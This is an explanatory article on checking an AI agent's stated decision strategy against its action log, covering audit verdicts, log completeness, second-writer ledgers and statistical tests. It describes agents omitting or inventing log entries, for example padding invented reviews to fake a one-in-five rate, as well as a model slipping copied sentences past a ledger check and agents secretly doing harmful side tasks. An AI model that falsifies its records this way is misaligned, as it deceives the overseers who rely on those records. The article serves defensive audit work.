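# Checking an agent's stated strategy against its action log

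## What does an auditor compare when checking an agent's account against its log?

An auditor compares a description of how an agent makes decisions with a record of what the agent observed and did, and works out whether both can be true. The agent may be a person, a company or software. The problem is older than today's AI systems. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, studied it in hospitals, where American health-privacy law lets a physician use a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment. An auditor there can see what the physician did with the record but has to infer why.

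Language-model agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they now send messages, query databases and issue payments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, which is reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, from auditability, the system property that makes auditing possible.

Take an online shop that lets an agent handle refund claims. The agent can pay a claim, refuse it or send it to a person for review. It says four things about how it decides:

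1. It refuses every claim without a receipt.
2. Of claims under $50 with a receipt, it sends one in five, drawn at random, to a person and pays the rest.
3. It pays a $90 claim only when it puts the chance of fraud below one in six, because a wrongly paid claim loses $90 and a review costs $15; otherwise it sends the claim for review.
4. It never uses the customer's postcode.

The one-in-six threshold comes from simple arithmetic. If the chance of fraud is p, paying loses 90p dollars on average, while a review costs 15 dollars whatever happens. Paying is cheaper exactly when 90p < 15, that is, when p < 1/6. (This assumes that a review always catches fraud and that the shop counts no other costs.)

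### The terms

These four statements are the agent's account. An account can come from the agent or from its operator, the organisation that runs the agent and usually holds its records.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Anything that receives observations and chooses actions | The shop's refund software |
| Observation | What reaches the agent at one moment | A $40 claim with a receipt |
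| Action | What the agent does in response | Paying the $40 |
| History | Everything the agent has observed and done up to a given moment | Nine claims, nine decisions, and the tenth claim now waiting |
| Strategy | A rule that gives, for every possible history, the action to take or the probability of each action | Refuse without a receipt; with one, review with probability 0.2 and pay with probability 0.8 |
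| Decision model | The goal, the beliefs and the picture of the environment behind a strategy | Lose as little money as possible; this claim has a 10% chance of fraud; a review costs $15 |
| Log | The record of observations and actions that the auditor receives, which may omit part of what happened | A spreadsheet of amounts, receipts and decisions, without the customers' messages |

A strategy can be written mathematically as a function. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as a function λ: H → Δ(A), where H is the set of histories, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. A fixed rule is the special case in which, for each history, one action has probability 1. The definition also fits a chatbot. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), the observations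 are the messages a user can send to a language model, and the actions are the messages the model can send back.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) states that a strategy must assign actions to every possible history, even those that have no chance of occurring. An account of a strategy therefore covers far more cases than any log. If every customer in March attaches a receipt, the receipt rule still applies to requests without one, but the March log contains no such requests to test it on.

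A second gap lies between what an agent does and how it comes to do it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* separates the agent function, the abstract mapping from what the agent perceives to what it does, from the program that implements it. Two quite different programs can implement the same function. A log samples the function's outputs, but people who ask for an account often want to know about the program.

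### Four kinds of claim

The receipt rule is a fixed rule, meaning it allows only one action for a given observation. To test it, the auditor needs to know whether each claim had a receipt and what the agent did with the claim.

The one-in-five rule gives probabilities, so no single decision can break it, provided the agent either paid the claim or sent it for review. The auditor instead checks the run of decisions to see whether one fifth of claims went to review and whether they were chosen at random. An agent that sends every fifth claim to a person gets the share exactly right but breaks the rule, because its choice isn't random.

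Under the $90 rule, the agent's action follows from a stated goal and a stated belief together. An auditor who sees a payment on a suspicious-looking claim cannot yet call it a breach, because the agent may have estimated the chance of fraud at 5%. A bad estimate is a different fault from ignoring the rule. To tell which occurred, the auditor needs to know what the agent believed when it decided, which ordinary transaction records seldom include.

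The claim that the agent does not use the postcode can mean that it gives each action the same probability in any two histories that differ only in postcode. A log rarely contains such a pair, because customers from different postcodes also differ in what they buy and how much they claim. The claim could also mean, more strictly, that the program never reads the postcode, which an auditor cannot confirm from the agent's decisions alone.

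The auditor must settle what the agent's statements mean before comparing them with the log. Two of them conflict over a $90 claim with no receipt. Under the first, the agent should refuse the claim, and under the second, it should pay or review it. The sensible fix is to limit the second statement to claims with receipts. The account also gives no rule for a $70 claim with a receipt, so the auditor can't count any decision on such a claim against the agent unless the postcode influenced it.

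*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) formally defines a claim about an agent as checkable only once someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it specifies none of these. The paper's worked example starts with a firm's statement that a person approves every external email, and narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March under version 3 of a named policy. The narrower claim leaves out emails without attachments, but an auditor could use a record to refute it.

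### Three verdicts

An account is contradicted if the log makes it impossible or very unlikely. It is consistent if the log does not contradict it, though it may still be false. It is undecidable if the available records could fit whether it is true or false.

The verdict on the receipt rule is "contradicted" if the log has one genuine entry for a paid claim without a receipt. It is "consistent" if a month of entries shows that the agent refused every claim that lacked a receipt. If the spreadsheet has no column for receipts, the verdict is "undecidable", and adding rows will not change it. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the system logged.

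The verdict is "consistent" if a breach in the period under audit would have been visible and the auditor found none, and "undecidable" if a breach would not have been visible. A consistent account can still be false, because the agent might break the receipt rule tomorrow. Zhao and colleagues use a more demanding verdict, "supported", which requires evidence that the records captured every action in scope and a finding that each one conformed.

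Contradiction is easier to reach than support, and their email case illustrates one reason. The records, which they constructed for teaching, include an email with an attachment that the firm's mail gateway delivered to an outside address. The server that issues approvals holds none for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim about March. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every March delivery to an approval and also rule out deliveries that left no trace. (How an auditor establishes that a record is genuine and complete is a question about the log, and a large one.)

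Complete records would not remove the asymmetry, since different strategies can produce the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a further test. If the X-ray had already settled the diagnosis, no sensible plan for treating the patient would include the referral, so the claim that it was for treatment fails. If the X-ray was unclear and the test was needed, the referral fits both treatment and profit, and the physician would follow the same strategy for either purpose in every state of the model. For this reason, they call proving compliance "practically impossible". They also say this matters little, because the physician is at least behaving as a compliant one would. That is fair if the auditor cares only about the conduct in the log, but less reassuring if the auditor wants to know what the physician will do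 when treatment and profit require different actions.

A log can contradict an agent's account to varying degrees. If the log holds 50 claims under $50 with receipts and the agent paid all of them, the one-in-five rule is still possible, but the chance of such a run under it is 0.8 to the power 50, about one in 70,000. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, treat the question as a statistical test of a hypothesis about another agent's behaviour. They warn that measures of fit describe how well a model matches the data, not necessarily whether it is correct.

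The claim that the agent did not use postcodes is the hardest to check. The log can almost never prove it, because some strategy that does use postcodes would have produced the same log. For instance, a strategy might treat customers differently only in a district from which no claim arrived. The claim is also hard to disprove, because refusal rates can differ between districts for innocent reasons. An auditor who has only the log will often have to conclude that the claim is undecidable.

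### What the auditor can reach

How far an audit can go beyond these verdicts depends on the auditor's access. The auditor may have only the log, the log and the chance to question the agent, or the log and the agent's internals, meaning the model's numerical weights and the activity inside it as it works.

Published papers use slightly different terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box" for access that only lets the auditor query a system and observe its outputs, "white-box" for access to its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" for access to information about its development and deployment, such as code and documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes logs as outside-the-box. A log records what happened to real customers, which an auditor cannot recover by asking test questions, so it is not simply a weaker form of querying.

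Questioning the agent gives the auditor control over the situation. The auditor can submit the same $40 claim twice with different postcodes to create the pair that the log lacks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this kind of access should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor look forward as well as back. It also calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which seems too strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists cases in which providers update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or swap in a weaker one under heavy load without notice, so an agent questioned in October may differ from the one that made the decisions in March.

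In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, and more queries usually helped more. Another task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or had substituted its response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor that saw only the yes-or-no output scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data it had, while auditors that could see further into the model scored higher.

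The contrast suggests that extra decisions help an auditor more than the agent's internals do for the receipt and one-in-five rules, which concern the agent's outputs. Internals should help more for the $90 rule and the postcode claim.

They do not detect lies reliably, though. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues had the auditing network judge whether a language model's reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts, its average score across four models was 0.90 without access to the model's internals and 0.98 with access to one internal layer. But even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on other types. The training lies were false answers that the models were instructed to give to true-or-false questions, which is quite different from an agent misdescribing its refund policy.

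According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed-source model as of January 2026.

### Where written reasoning belongs

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log this reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Outsiders may see it only on restricted terms, so it may not solve the problem of access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites the case of Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that had rate-limited access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models.

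Reasoning stored in the log is still part of the agent's account, and the auditor has to test it like the rest. Suppose the refund agent writes "fraud risk about 10%, below one in six, so pay" and then pays $90. The entry is good evidence that the model produced this sentence before the payment, but it does not establish that the 10% estimate caused the payment. The model might have been responding to the postcode and have produced a respectable reason along the way. How often such text matches the real process is an experimental question. If instead a separate program computed the fraud score and ordinary code compared it with one sixth, the auditor could inspect the code and rerun the comparison.

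*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents trained by trial and error. It separates evidence that a record is accurate, evidence that two strategies produce the same behaviour, and evidence of what caused a decision. Re-executing the recorded steps verifies the record but cannot establish that whoever kept it was honest.

Written reasoning is still useful because it gives the auditor more statements to check against the actions. If the agent puts the fraud risk at 30% in its notes and then pays the $90, either the written estimate wasn't its real one or it broke its own rule. The auditor can tell that one of these happened without looking inside the model.

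## How far can the log itself be trusted?

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called a harness, passes that text to tools, returns the results to the model and usually writes the agent's log. An auditor who checks the agent's account of its strategy against the log may therefore be comparing two documents from the same organisation, or even from the same program.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, looked through the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that allowed additions but no changes, which the framework again wrote itself. (A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen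 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People checked some of the study's other readings of the code, but not this one.)

Such logs can lose material unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, Dai and colleagues found that the log omitted replies rejected for this or one other reason. Every saved entry was true and the log looked complete, but an auditor who wants to know how an agent decides would miss real evidence. If the refund agent tries to pay three claims at once and the harness stops it, no money moves, but the attempt still reveals something about the agent's strategy.

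### What a self-written log can prove

Zhao and colleagues work out which verdicts such a log can justify. In their model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out but never records one it did not take. A second writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. Zhao and colleagues call a rule for reaching verdicts sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

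Suppose the refund agent's log contains two payments, each on a claim with a receipt. Those may be the only payments, or the agent may also have paid a claim without a receipt and left that payment out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent made the extra payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

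A log with ten thousand flawless entries can omit a payment just as easily as a log with two. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation. One way to get them is to have a second writer record every action of the relevant kind, as the shop's bank already does for payments.

This is a strict standard, because a sound rule must never be wrong. Zhao and colleagues do not consider sampling. An auditor who accepts a small chance of error could check a random sample of bank payments against the log. This would take much less work but support a weaker conclusion, and it would still require the bank's records.

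Contradicting an agent's stated strategy takes far less evidence than confirming it. Suppose the bank's accurate records show that the refund agent paid a particular claim, and the server where customers upload receipts, which another team runs, has a complete record with no receipt for that claim. The agent therefore broke the rule by paying without a receipt, whatever else is missing from the log. The server's record must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the customer might have sent a receipt that it doesn't show.

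Approvals raise the same problem as payments. If the only evidence that a person reviewed a claim is the agent's own entry, the records could be the same even if nobody reviewed it. Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound rule lets a checker infer human approval from such evidence. The approval has to appear in a record that the agent doesn't write and that shows what the person approved, such as the amount and the recipient.

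### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

These results apply to the external-email case. A person must approve each email with an attachment before it leaves the firm, and a separate server issues the approval.

For one email, three separately written records agree. The server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved sending a particular file to a particular address, the gateway logged the file's delivery to that address at 10:02:15, and the agent's log has a corresponding entry. This email therefore met the policy.

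The agent's entry for another email mentions no approval, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Approval may have been given, so the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report the lost log as a record-keeping fault, separate from the verdict on the email.

A harder problem is that a log can pass every cryptographic check and still be incomplete. The firm's agent log is hash-chained and signed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing the second entry breaks its match with the third. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key vouched for the entries. The firm's log passes both checks, but it contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

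The checks succeed because the three entries are consistent with one another even without a fourth. They test whether anyone changed the entries (integrity), but not whether any are missing (completeness).

The log's fingerprints and signature don't prove by themselves that it is unaltered, because whoever keeps the log can delete an entry, recompute all the later fingerprints and sign the new chain. An outside party can detect this only if it holds a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint taken before the change. In this case nobody outside the firm holds one. Even a checkpoint would not reveal an email that never had an entry, because it protects only the entries that the agent had submitted.

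The fourth email does not yet prove a violation. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The approval server has no record matching the email, but the gateway identifies only the account, not who used it. The verdict stays undecidable until another record, such as a log of which program connected to the gateway, shows who sent the email.

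Financial auditors have long tested separately whether a company's books are complete. They start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and look for the matching entries in the books. To test whether the recorded events happened, they work in the opposite direction, from the books to the outside sources. An auditor can run both tests on an agent's log if a second record of the agent's actions exists.

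*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that anchors its log to a blockchain so that outsiders can detect changes. The paper lists completeness as a non-goal, because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

Dai and colleagues tested what happens when a log is false from the start. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then altered the harness to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

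### If the agent can invent entries

Aider's added sentences break an assumption in the proofs, which is that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them.

The results about support still hold if an agent can invent log entries as well as omit them. More possible worlds then fit any given log, so support is harder to establish. The contradiction result is less robust. In the email case, the clearest violation is an email with no approval in the server's log. The gateway shows that the email left from the agent's account, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it, rather than a person using the account. If that entry could be false, the verdict becomes "undecidable" unless another record identifies the sender. Few agents would have a reason to invent evidence against themselves, but a faulty harness might attribute a person's email to the agent.

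Inventing log entries helps an agent pass a test more than omitting them does. Suppose the refund agent says it sends one in five claims under $50 with receipts to a person, but it handled 100 such claims and sent only 5. If it can only omit entries, it has to drop 75 payments from the log to bring the share up to 20%. If it can invent entries, adding 19 reviews that never took place gives 24 out of 119, which is also about 20%. The bank's records would expose the missing payments but not the invented reviews, since a review moves no money. To catch those, the auditor needs a list of cases from the people who do the reviewing.

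### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

An auditor without a second record might still notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often readers notice.

The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran three of the harnesses again with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs.

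The researchers took 115 logs from the original runs and made one change in a copy of each. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, changing a failed test to a passed one) or added one for something that never happened. The changes had to be subtle enough that a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the copy more often than chance. Three language models then read each log on its own. Twenty people did the same, with three assigned to each log and the majority deciding.

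| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered logs but also two in five genuine ones, so the 85% overstates how well it can tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from genuine ones, but it still missed half of the changes. It caught 66% of the fabrications and only 39% of the omissions. These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to detect.

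The models were far better at identifying what had gone wrong in a run. They named the fault in 74% to 91% of the original runs when they had the log, but in 17% or less when they saw only the final code. A log can therefore be very informative even to a reader who cannot check it.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues had them quote the passages they relied on and classify each one. The models classified 87% to 96% of the passages as resting on more than the agent's words. A mechanical check of who had written each passage put the share at 41% to 69%, even though it counted tool results recorded by the harness itself toward that share. This matters for any audit that uses a language model to read logs and rate how well the evidence supports its answer.

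### What a second writer adds

To address this, the researchers had a process outside the harness's control write a second log, which they called the ledger. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared the two logs mechanically, counting entries found only in the ledger as omissions from the harness's log and entries found only in the harness's log as fabrications or rewrites.

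This comparison caught all 28 of the false logs that aider's hash chain had passed. It also caught 98 of the 115 altered logs that the readers had examined, but the researchers had written the comparison rules on those same logs and could use the originals. The DeepSeek runs were a fairer test because the comparison worked from one unfamiliar log at a time, and it caught 109 of 115 alterations. However, with only the exceptions named in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Adding exceptions after reading the logs cut this to one, but that is weak evidence of how the method would do on new logs.

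For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers therefore fixed every rule before the first log existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabricated material flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, each because SWE-agent had actually dropped a tool call. This is the best evidence in the study, though it comes from short programming tasks in a sandbox that the researchers controlled.

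In one test, a language model was given the comparison rules and the ledger and asked to slip false entries past the check. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the check tested only whether a sentence had occurred and not how many times. A one-line fix then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

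The second writer's position determines which false entries it can catch. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a passed one before either the model or the log received the result, so the ledger of messages contained the same false result as the log. The ledger of programs had separately recorded that the test failed, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Likewise, for the refund agent, a record of messages alone could not establish that the money left the bank.

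It also matters who controls the second record. In these experiments the operator ran the ledger, so it guarded against a faulty or dishonest harness but not against a dishonest operator. The researchers partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, which matched the ledger exactly. European law will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify whose records would settle a particular claim.

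A record that the model cannot alter may still depend on the harness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the HarnessAudit framework and used it to test ten model-harness combinations on 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. They aimed to gather evidence only from channels that the agents could neither manipulate nor anticipate. The agents worked on simulated services whose databases the auditors could inspect afterwards, and the rules for judging the agents stayed hidden until each run ended.

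The sequence of actions, however, came partly from session files written by harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. If a harness dropped a tool call, as SWE-agent did, its session file would have the same gap. The database copy would show whether an agent had changed a record, but not whether it had only read one. The design is sound for catching a model that misreports its actions, but weaker when the harness keeps poor records.

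### What else a usable log must contain

A genuine and complete log can still be useless if it records the wrong information. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for a defensible audit and propose measures for each. The refund examples below show how a log might fail them.

| Dimension | What it measures | A refund log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | How many relevant actions are in the record, and how many of the necessary details survive | It lists a payment without the amount |
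| Lifecycle coverage | How much of the surrounding process is on record, including retries, approvals and handovers | It omits a blocked attempt that came before the payment |
| Policy checkability | How many of the policies the record can settle | It has no field for receipts |
| Responsibility attribution | How many actions have a full chain from the person who asked to the tool that acted | It names the agent that paid, but not the agent that told it to |
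| Evidence integrity | How well the record is protected: not at all, append-only, hash-chained or signed | Anyone can edit the spreadsheet |

Action recoverability includes the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many relevant actions took place. The log alone can't establish that total. In the email case, a log could reach the highest integrity level, with every entry signed, and still omit the fourth email. The framework also leaves each deployment to decide how high a score is good enough, without evidence for where to set the threshold.

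Keeping better records doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. They report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. If a separate team ran such a program and the agent couldn't bypass it, the program could write a second record of the agent's actions.

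### When the log is missing

Sometimes the auditor has no log because someone pasted an agent's output into a report or an email without the records. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to recover at least who wrote what when several agents produced a text together. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. An auditor with a list of the keys scores each stretch of the finished text against every key and marks where the best match changes from one agent to another.

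*Auditable Agents* reports that, for teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity to the true order of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Results were much weaker on a harder test that used transcripts of failed runs. With all names removed, the method pointed to the agent responsible for the failure in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, although the alternatives did so in at most 4.2%.

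The keys must be in place before the agents write anything, and the agents must use them honestly. The experiments covered accidental damage to the text, such as missing names and scrambled boundaries, but not deliberate attempts to remove the signal. The evidence for both the method and Aegis comes from their developers, and Nian and colleagues say independent replication would strengthen it.

The method also shows only which agent wrote a message, not what that agent did. It could trace "your $40 refund is on its way" to the refund agent, but the auditor would still have to ask the bank whether the money was sent.

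## When do recorded actions contradict a stated strategy?

Checking a stated strategy against an action log requires turning the strategy into a rule that gives a definite answer for each entry. Even when the log is genuine and complete, two careful people can write different rules and reach opposite verdicts.

The refund agent's stated strategy is to send one in five small claims with receipts, chosen at random, to a person for review. This could mean that the agent makes a separate draw for each claim, with a 20% chance of review, or that it shuffles each batch of 100 claims and picks exactly 20. If the log holds one batch of 100 claims with 17 reviews, it contradicts the strategy under the batch reading. With separate draws, 17 or fewer reviews would occur about 27% of the time, so the same log doesn't contradict the strategy.

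The receipt rule has similar gaps. "Receipt" might or might not cover a card statement, and a customer might send the receipt an hour after the agent paid. If the agent refers a claim that has no receipt to a person, it has not literally refused the claim, though few people would object. An auditor who looks at the decisions first will be tempted by the reading with the more interesting result. If several readings are reasonable and the operator won't say which it meant, it is safest to call the account contradicted only when the log contradicts all of them.

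### Turning a privacy policy into rules

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu) automates this translation for privacy policies, in which companies state what they do with personal data. The tool runs on the user's computer, monitors the traffic between an agent, its language model and outside tools, and compares that traffic with the policy.

Four language models (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek) first convert the policy into entries with five fields: the type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The tool keeps an entry if at least three models extract it. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, each vote would shift the odds that an entry is correct by a factor of four. Three votes against one would leave odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Zheng and colleagues call the independence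 assumption idealised, and the real figure is likely to be lower because language models share much of their training text and probably some of their mistakes.

Voting can also discard a correct reading. OpenAI's policy mentions temporary chats only in its section on retention, and DeepSeek was the only model to list them as a category of data, so a three-vote threshold drops that category.

The tool then uses Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, to look for personal data in the agent's traffic, and fills in the other fields from context. A small program tracks the collection, use and disclosure of each type of data and reports a violation when a step doesn't match the policy. A table of categories lets the tool match an email address to a policy's "contact information". In one demonstration, the user forbade the agent to share personal email addresses with outside tools, then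 asked it to find out more about a friend called Bob. The agent put Bob's email address into a web search, and the tool flagged the message.

By Zheng and colleagues' count, OpenAI's policy names 29 types of data and six purposes, but the final rules translated from it have only 17 types and two purposes. The two purposes are "relevant" and "irrelevant", and data count as relevant if they reappear later in the task. A company could therefore promise to use an address only for security, use it for something else in the same task, and still pass. The tool measures retention by how long after collection the data reappear in the traffic, so it can't detect data that sit unused on a server.

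The detector also makes mistakes. On 100 prompts from one test set, it found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of what it flagged was correct. On 100 samples from a harder set, it found 52%, and 64% of what it flagged was correct. The tool's formal guarantee that a "compliant" verdict is right depends on the detector missing nothing. The experiments test the tool's parts separately and don't measure how often the final verdict is right, so I would treat a flagged message as a reason to investigate and a clean report as weak evidence of compliance.

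AudAgent flags any sensitive data of a type that the policy doesn't cover. This protects the user, but it treats whatever the policy omits as prohibited. The refund agent's stated strategy doesn't cover $70 claims, so its actions on those claims can't contradict it.

### Having a language model check the rules

An auditor may have hundreds of logs and a new rule every month. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a cheaper way to do the reading. A language model reads each log once, without knowing the rules, and writes a summary of what the agent did. Later, a second copy of the model checks each rule against the summary alone. (They call the summary a ledger. It comes from the log itself, so unlike the independent ledger in Dai and colleagues' experiments, it can't reveal what the log left out.)

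The study checked 900 logs from three sets of agent tests against rules such as "do not email anyone whose address the user did not mention". A script worked out the right answers from the recorded results of the agents' tool calls. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote the summaries and did most of the checks. For comparison, the same model and a 31-billion-parameter version reread the full log for every rule.

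The error rates below come from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The researchers used half of the logs to set each rule's alarm threshold, allowing at most 10% false alarms, and measured the errors on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

| Reader | Single-action rules: breaches caught | Single-action rules: false alarms | Rules combining several facts: breaches caught | Rules combining several facts: false alarms |
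|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B model with summary | 78% | 1.3% | 60% | 4.9% |
| 12B model with full log | 54% | 2.7% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 31B model with full log | 84% | 1.5% | 45% | 3.0% |

The summaries helped the small model considerably, and checking eight rules with them took about a fifth as much text processing as rereading. Even so, the best reader in the table missed two in five breaches of the rules that combine facts.

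Of the 300 logs, 93 contained a breach of the rule about unmentioned recipients. Without tuned thresholds, the large model missed 69 of these, and the small model missed 20 with summaries and 6 when it reread the logs. However, when rereading, the small model also flagged 198 of the 207 logs that had no breach.

Replacing tool names with plain descriptions of the same actions lowered the small model's score on a set of telecom logs from 0.97 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With summaries, its score barely changed, but the summaries often omitted who had acted. In 14 telecom logs, the summary recorded that roaming had been switched on but not that the customer had done it, and the reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of them. Rereading also worked better for rules about the content of messages, because the summaries focused on actions.

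The researchers found that some of their own rules could be read in more than one way. One rule forbade bookings through an airport that the user had not named, and their script counted JFK as unnamed when the user had said "New York". They dropped that rule and another like it. In SHADE-Arena, an agent can email a contact by name, so the record of the sent message shows no address. The script treats such an email as no breach. The readers' most confident false alarms were about these emails, and whether those alarms are mistakes depends on what the rule means.

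A false alarm wastes only the auditor's time, because the auditor can check the entry behind it by hand, but a missed breach leaves nothing to check. A reader is more likely to catch at least one breach when there are several, but multiplying the miss rates underestimates the chance of missing them all, because misses cluster. Most of the summary reader's misses on the recipient rule came from a single task. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test agents that try to keep evidence out of the summary, and readers would presumably miss more of those agents' breaches.

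### One exception refutes a fixed rule

Suppose the auditor follows up on an alarm and finds a $60 payment on a claim without a receipt. If the bank's and the upload server's records confirm this, and the agent was running the version that the account describes, the first part of the refund account is false, even if the log also contains ten thousand correct refusals.

Confirming apparent exceptions matters because logs contain errors. If the receipts column is wrong once in a thousand entries, a log with 10,000 properly paid claims will show about ten payments that seem to break the rule. Many unconfirmed exceptions may therefore be weaker evidence than a single exception that the auditor has traced to bank and server records.

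The operator may reply that the agent refuses *almost* every claim without a receipt. One payment without a receipt doesn't refute this revised account, but nobody can test it until "almost every" is replaced with a number, such as "at least 99 in 100".

A short log may also contain no examples of a rare breach. If an agent pays 1% of the claims that lack receipts, there is a 37% chance that a log of 100 such claims will contain no breach. With 300 such claims, the chance is about 5%. These figures assume that the agent is equally likely to breach its strategy on each claim, which is false if it pays only in some unusual situation that never occurs in the log.

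### How many cases does a stated probability need?

For the one-in-five rule, suppose the log shows 10 reviews from 100 eligible claims. If the agent independently gives each claim a 20% chance of review, the probability of 10 or fewer reviews is about 0.6%. An auditor who decided beforehand to reject the agent's account if this probability fell below 1% would conclude that the log contradicts it.

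The 0.6% is the chance of such a low count if the account is true, not the chance that the account is true, which also depends on how plausible the account was to begin with. The 1% threshold, usually written α, is the error rate that the auditor accepts, so an auditor who tests 1,000 truthful agents will wrongly reject up to ten on average.

To work out how many cases the auditor needs, let p be the stated rate of review and q the agent's real rate. Take a log of n claims with k reviews. Its probability under q, divided by its probability under p, is

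(q/p)^k × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(n − k).

Suppose the auditor rejects the account whenever this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α is 1%. Every rejected log is then at least 100 times as probable under q as under p. Together, the rejected logs have probability at most 1 under q, so they have probability at most 1/100 under p. A truthful agent's account therefore has at most a 1% chance of being rejected.

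If the agent really reviews at rate q, about nq of the n claims go to review. Putting k = nq into the ratio and taking the natural logarithm gives n × D, where

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It measures how much evidence against the stated rate an average case adds, and it is zero only when the two rates are equal. The evidence reaches the threshold when nD = ln(1/α), so the number of cases needed is approximately

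n ≈ ln(1/α) / D.

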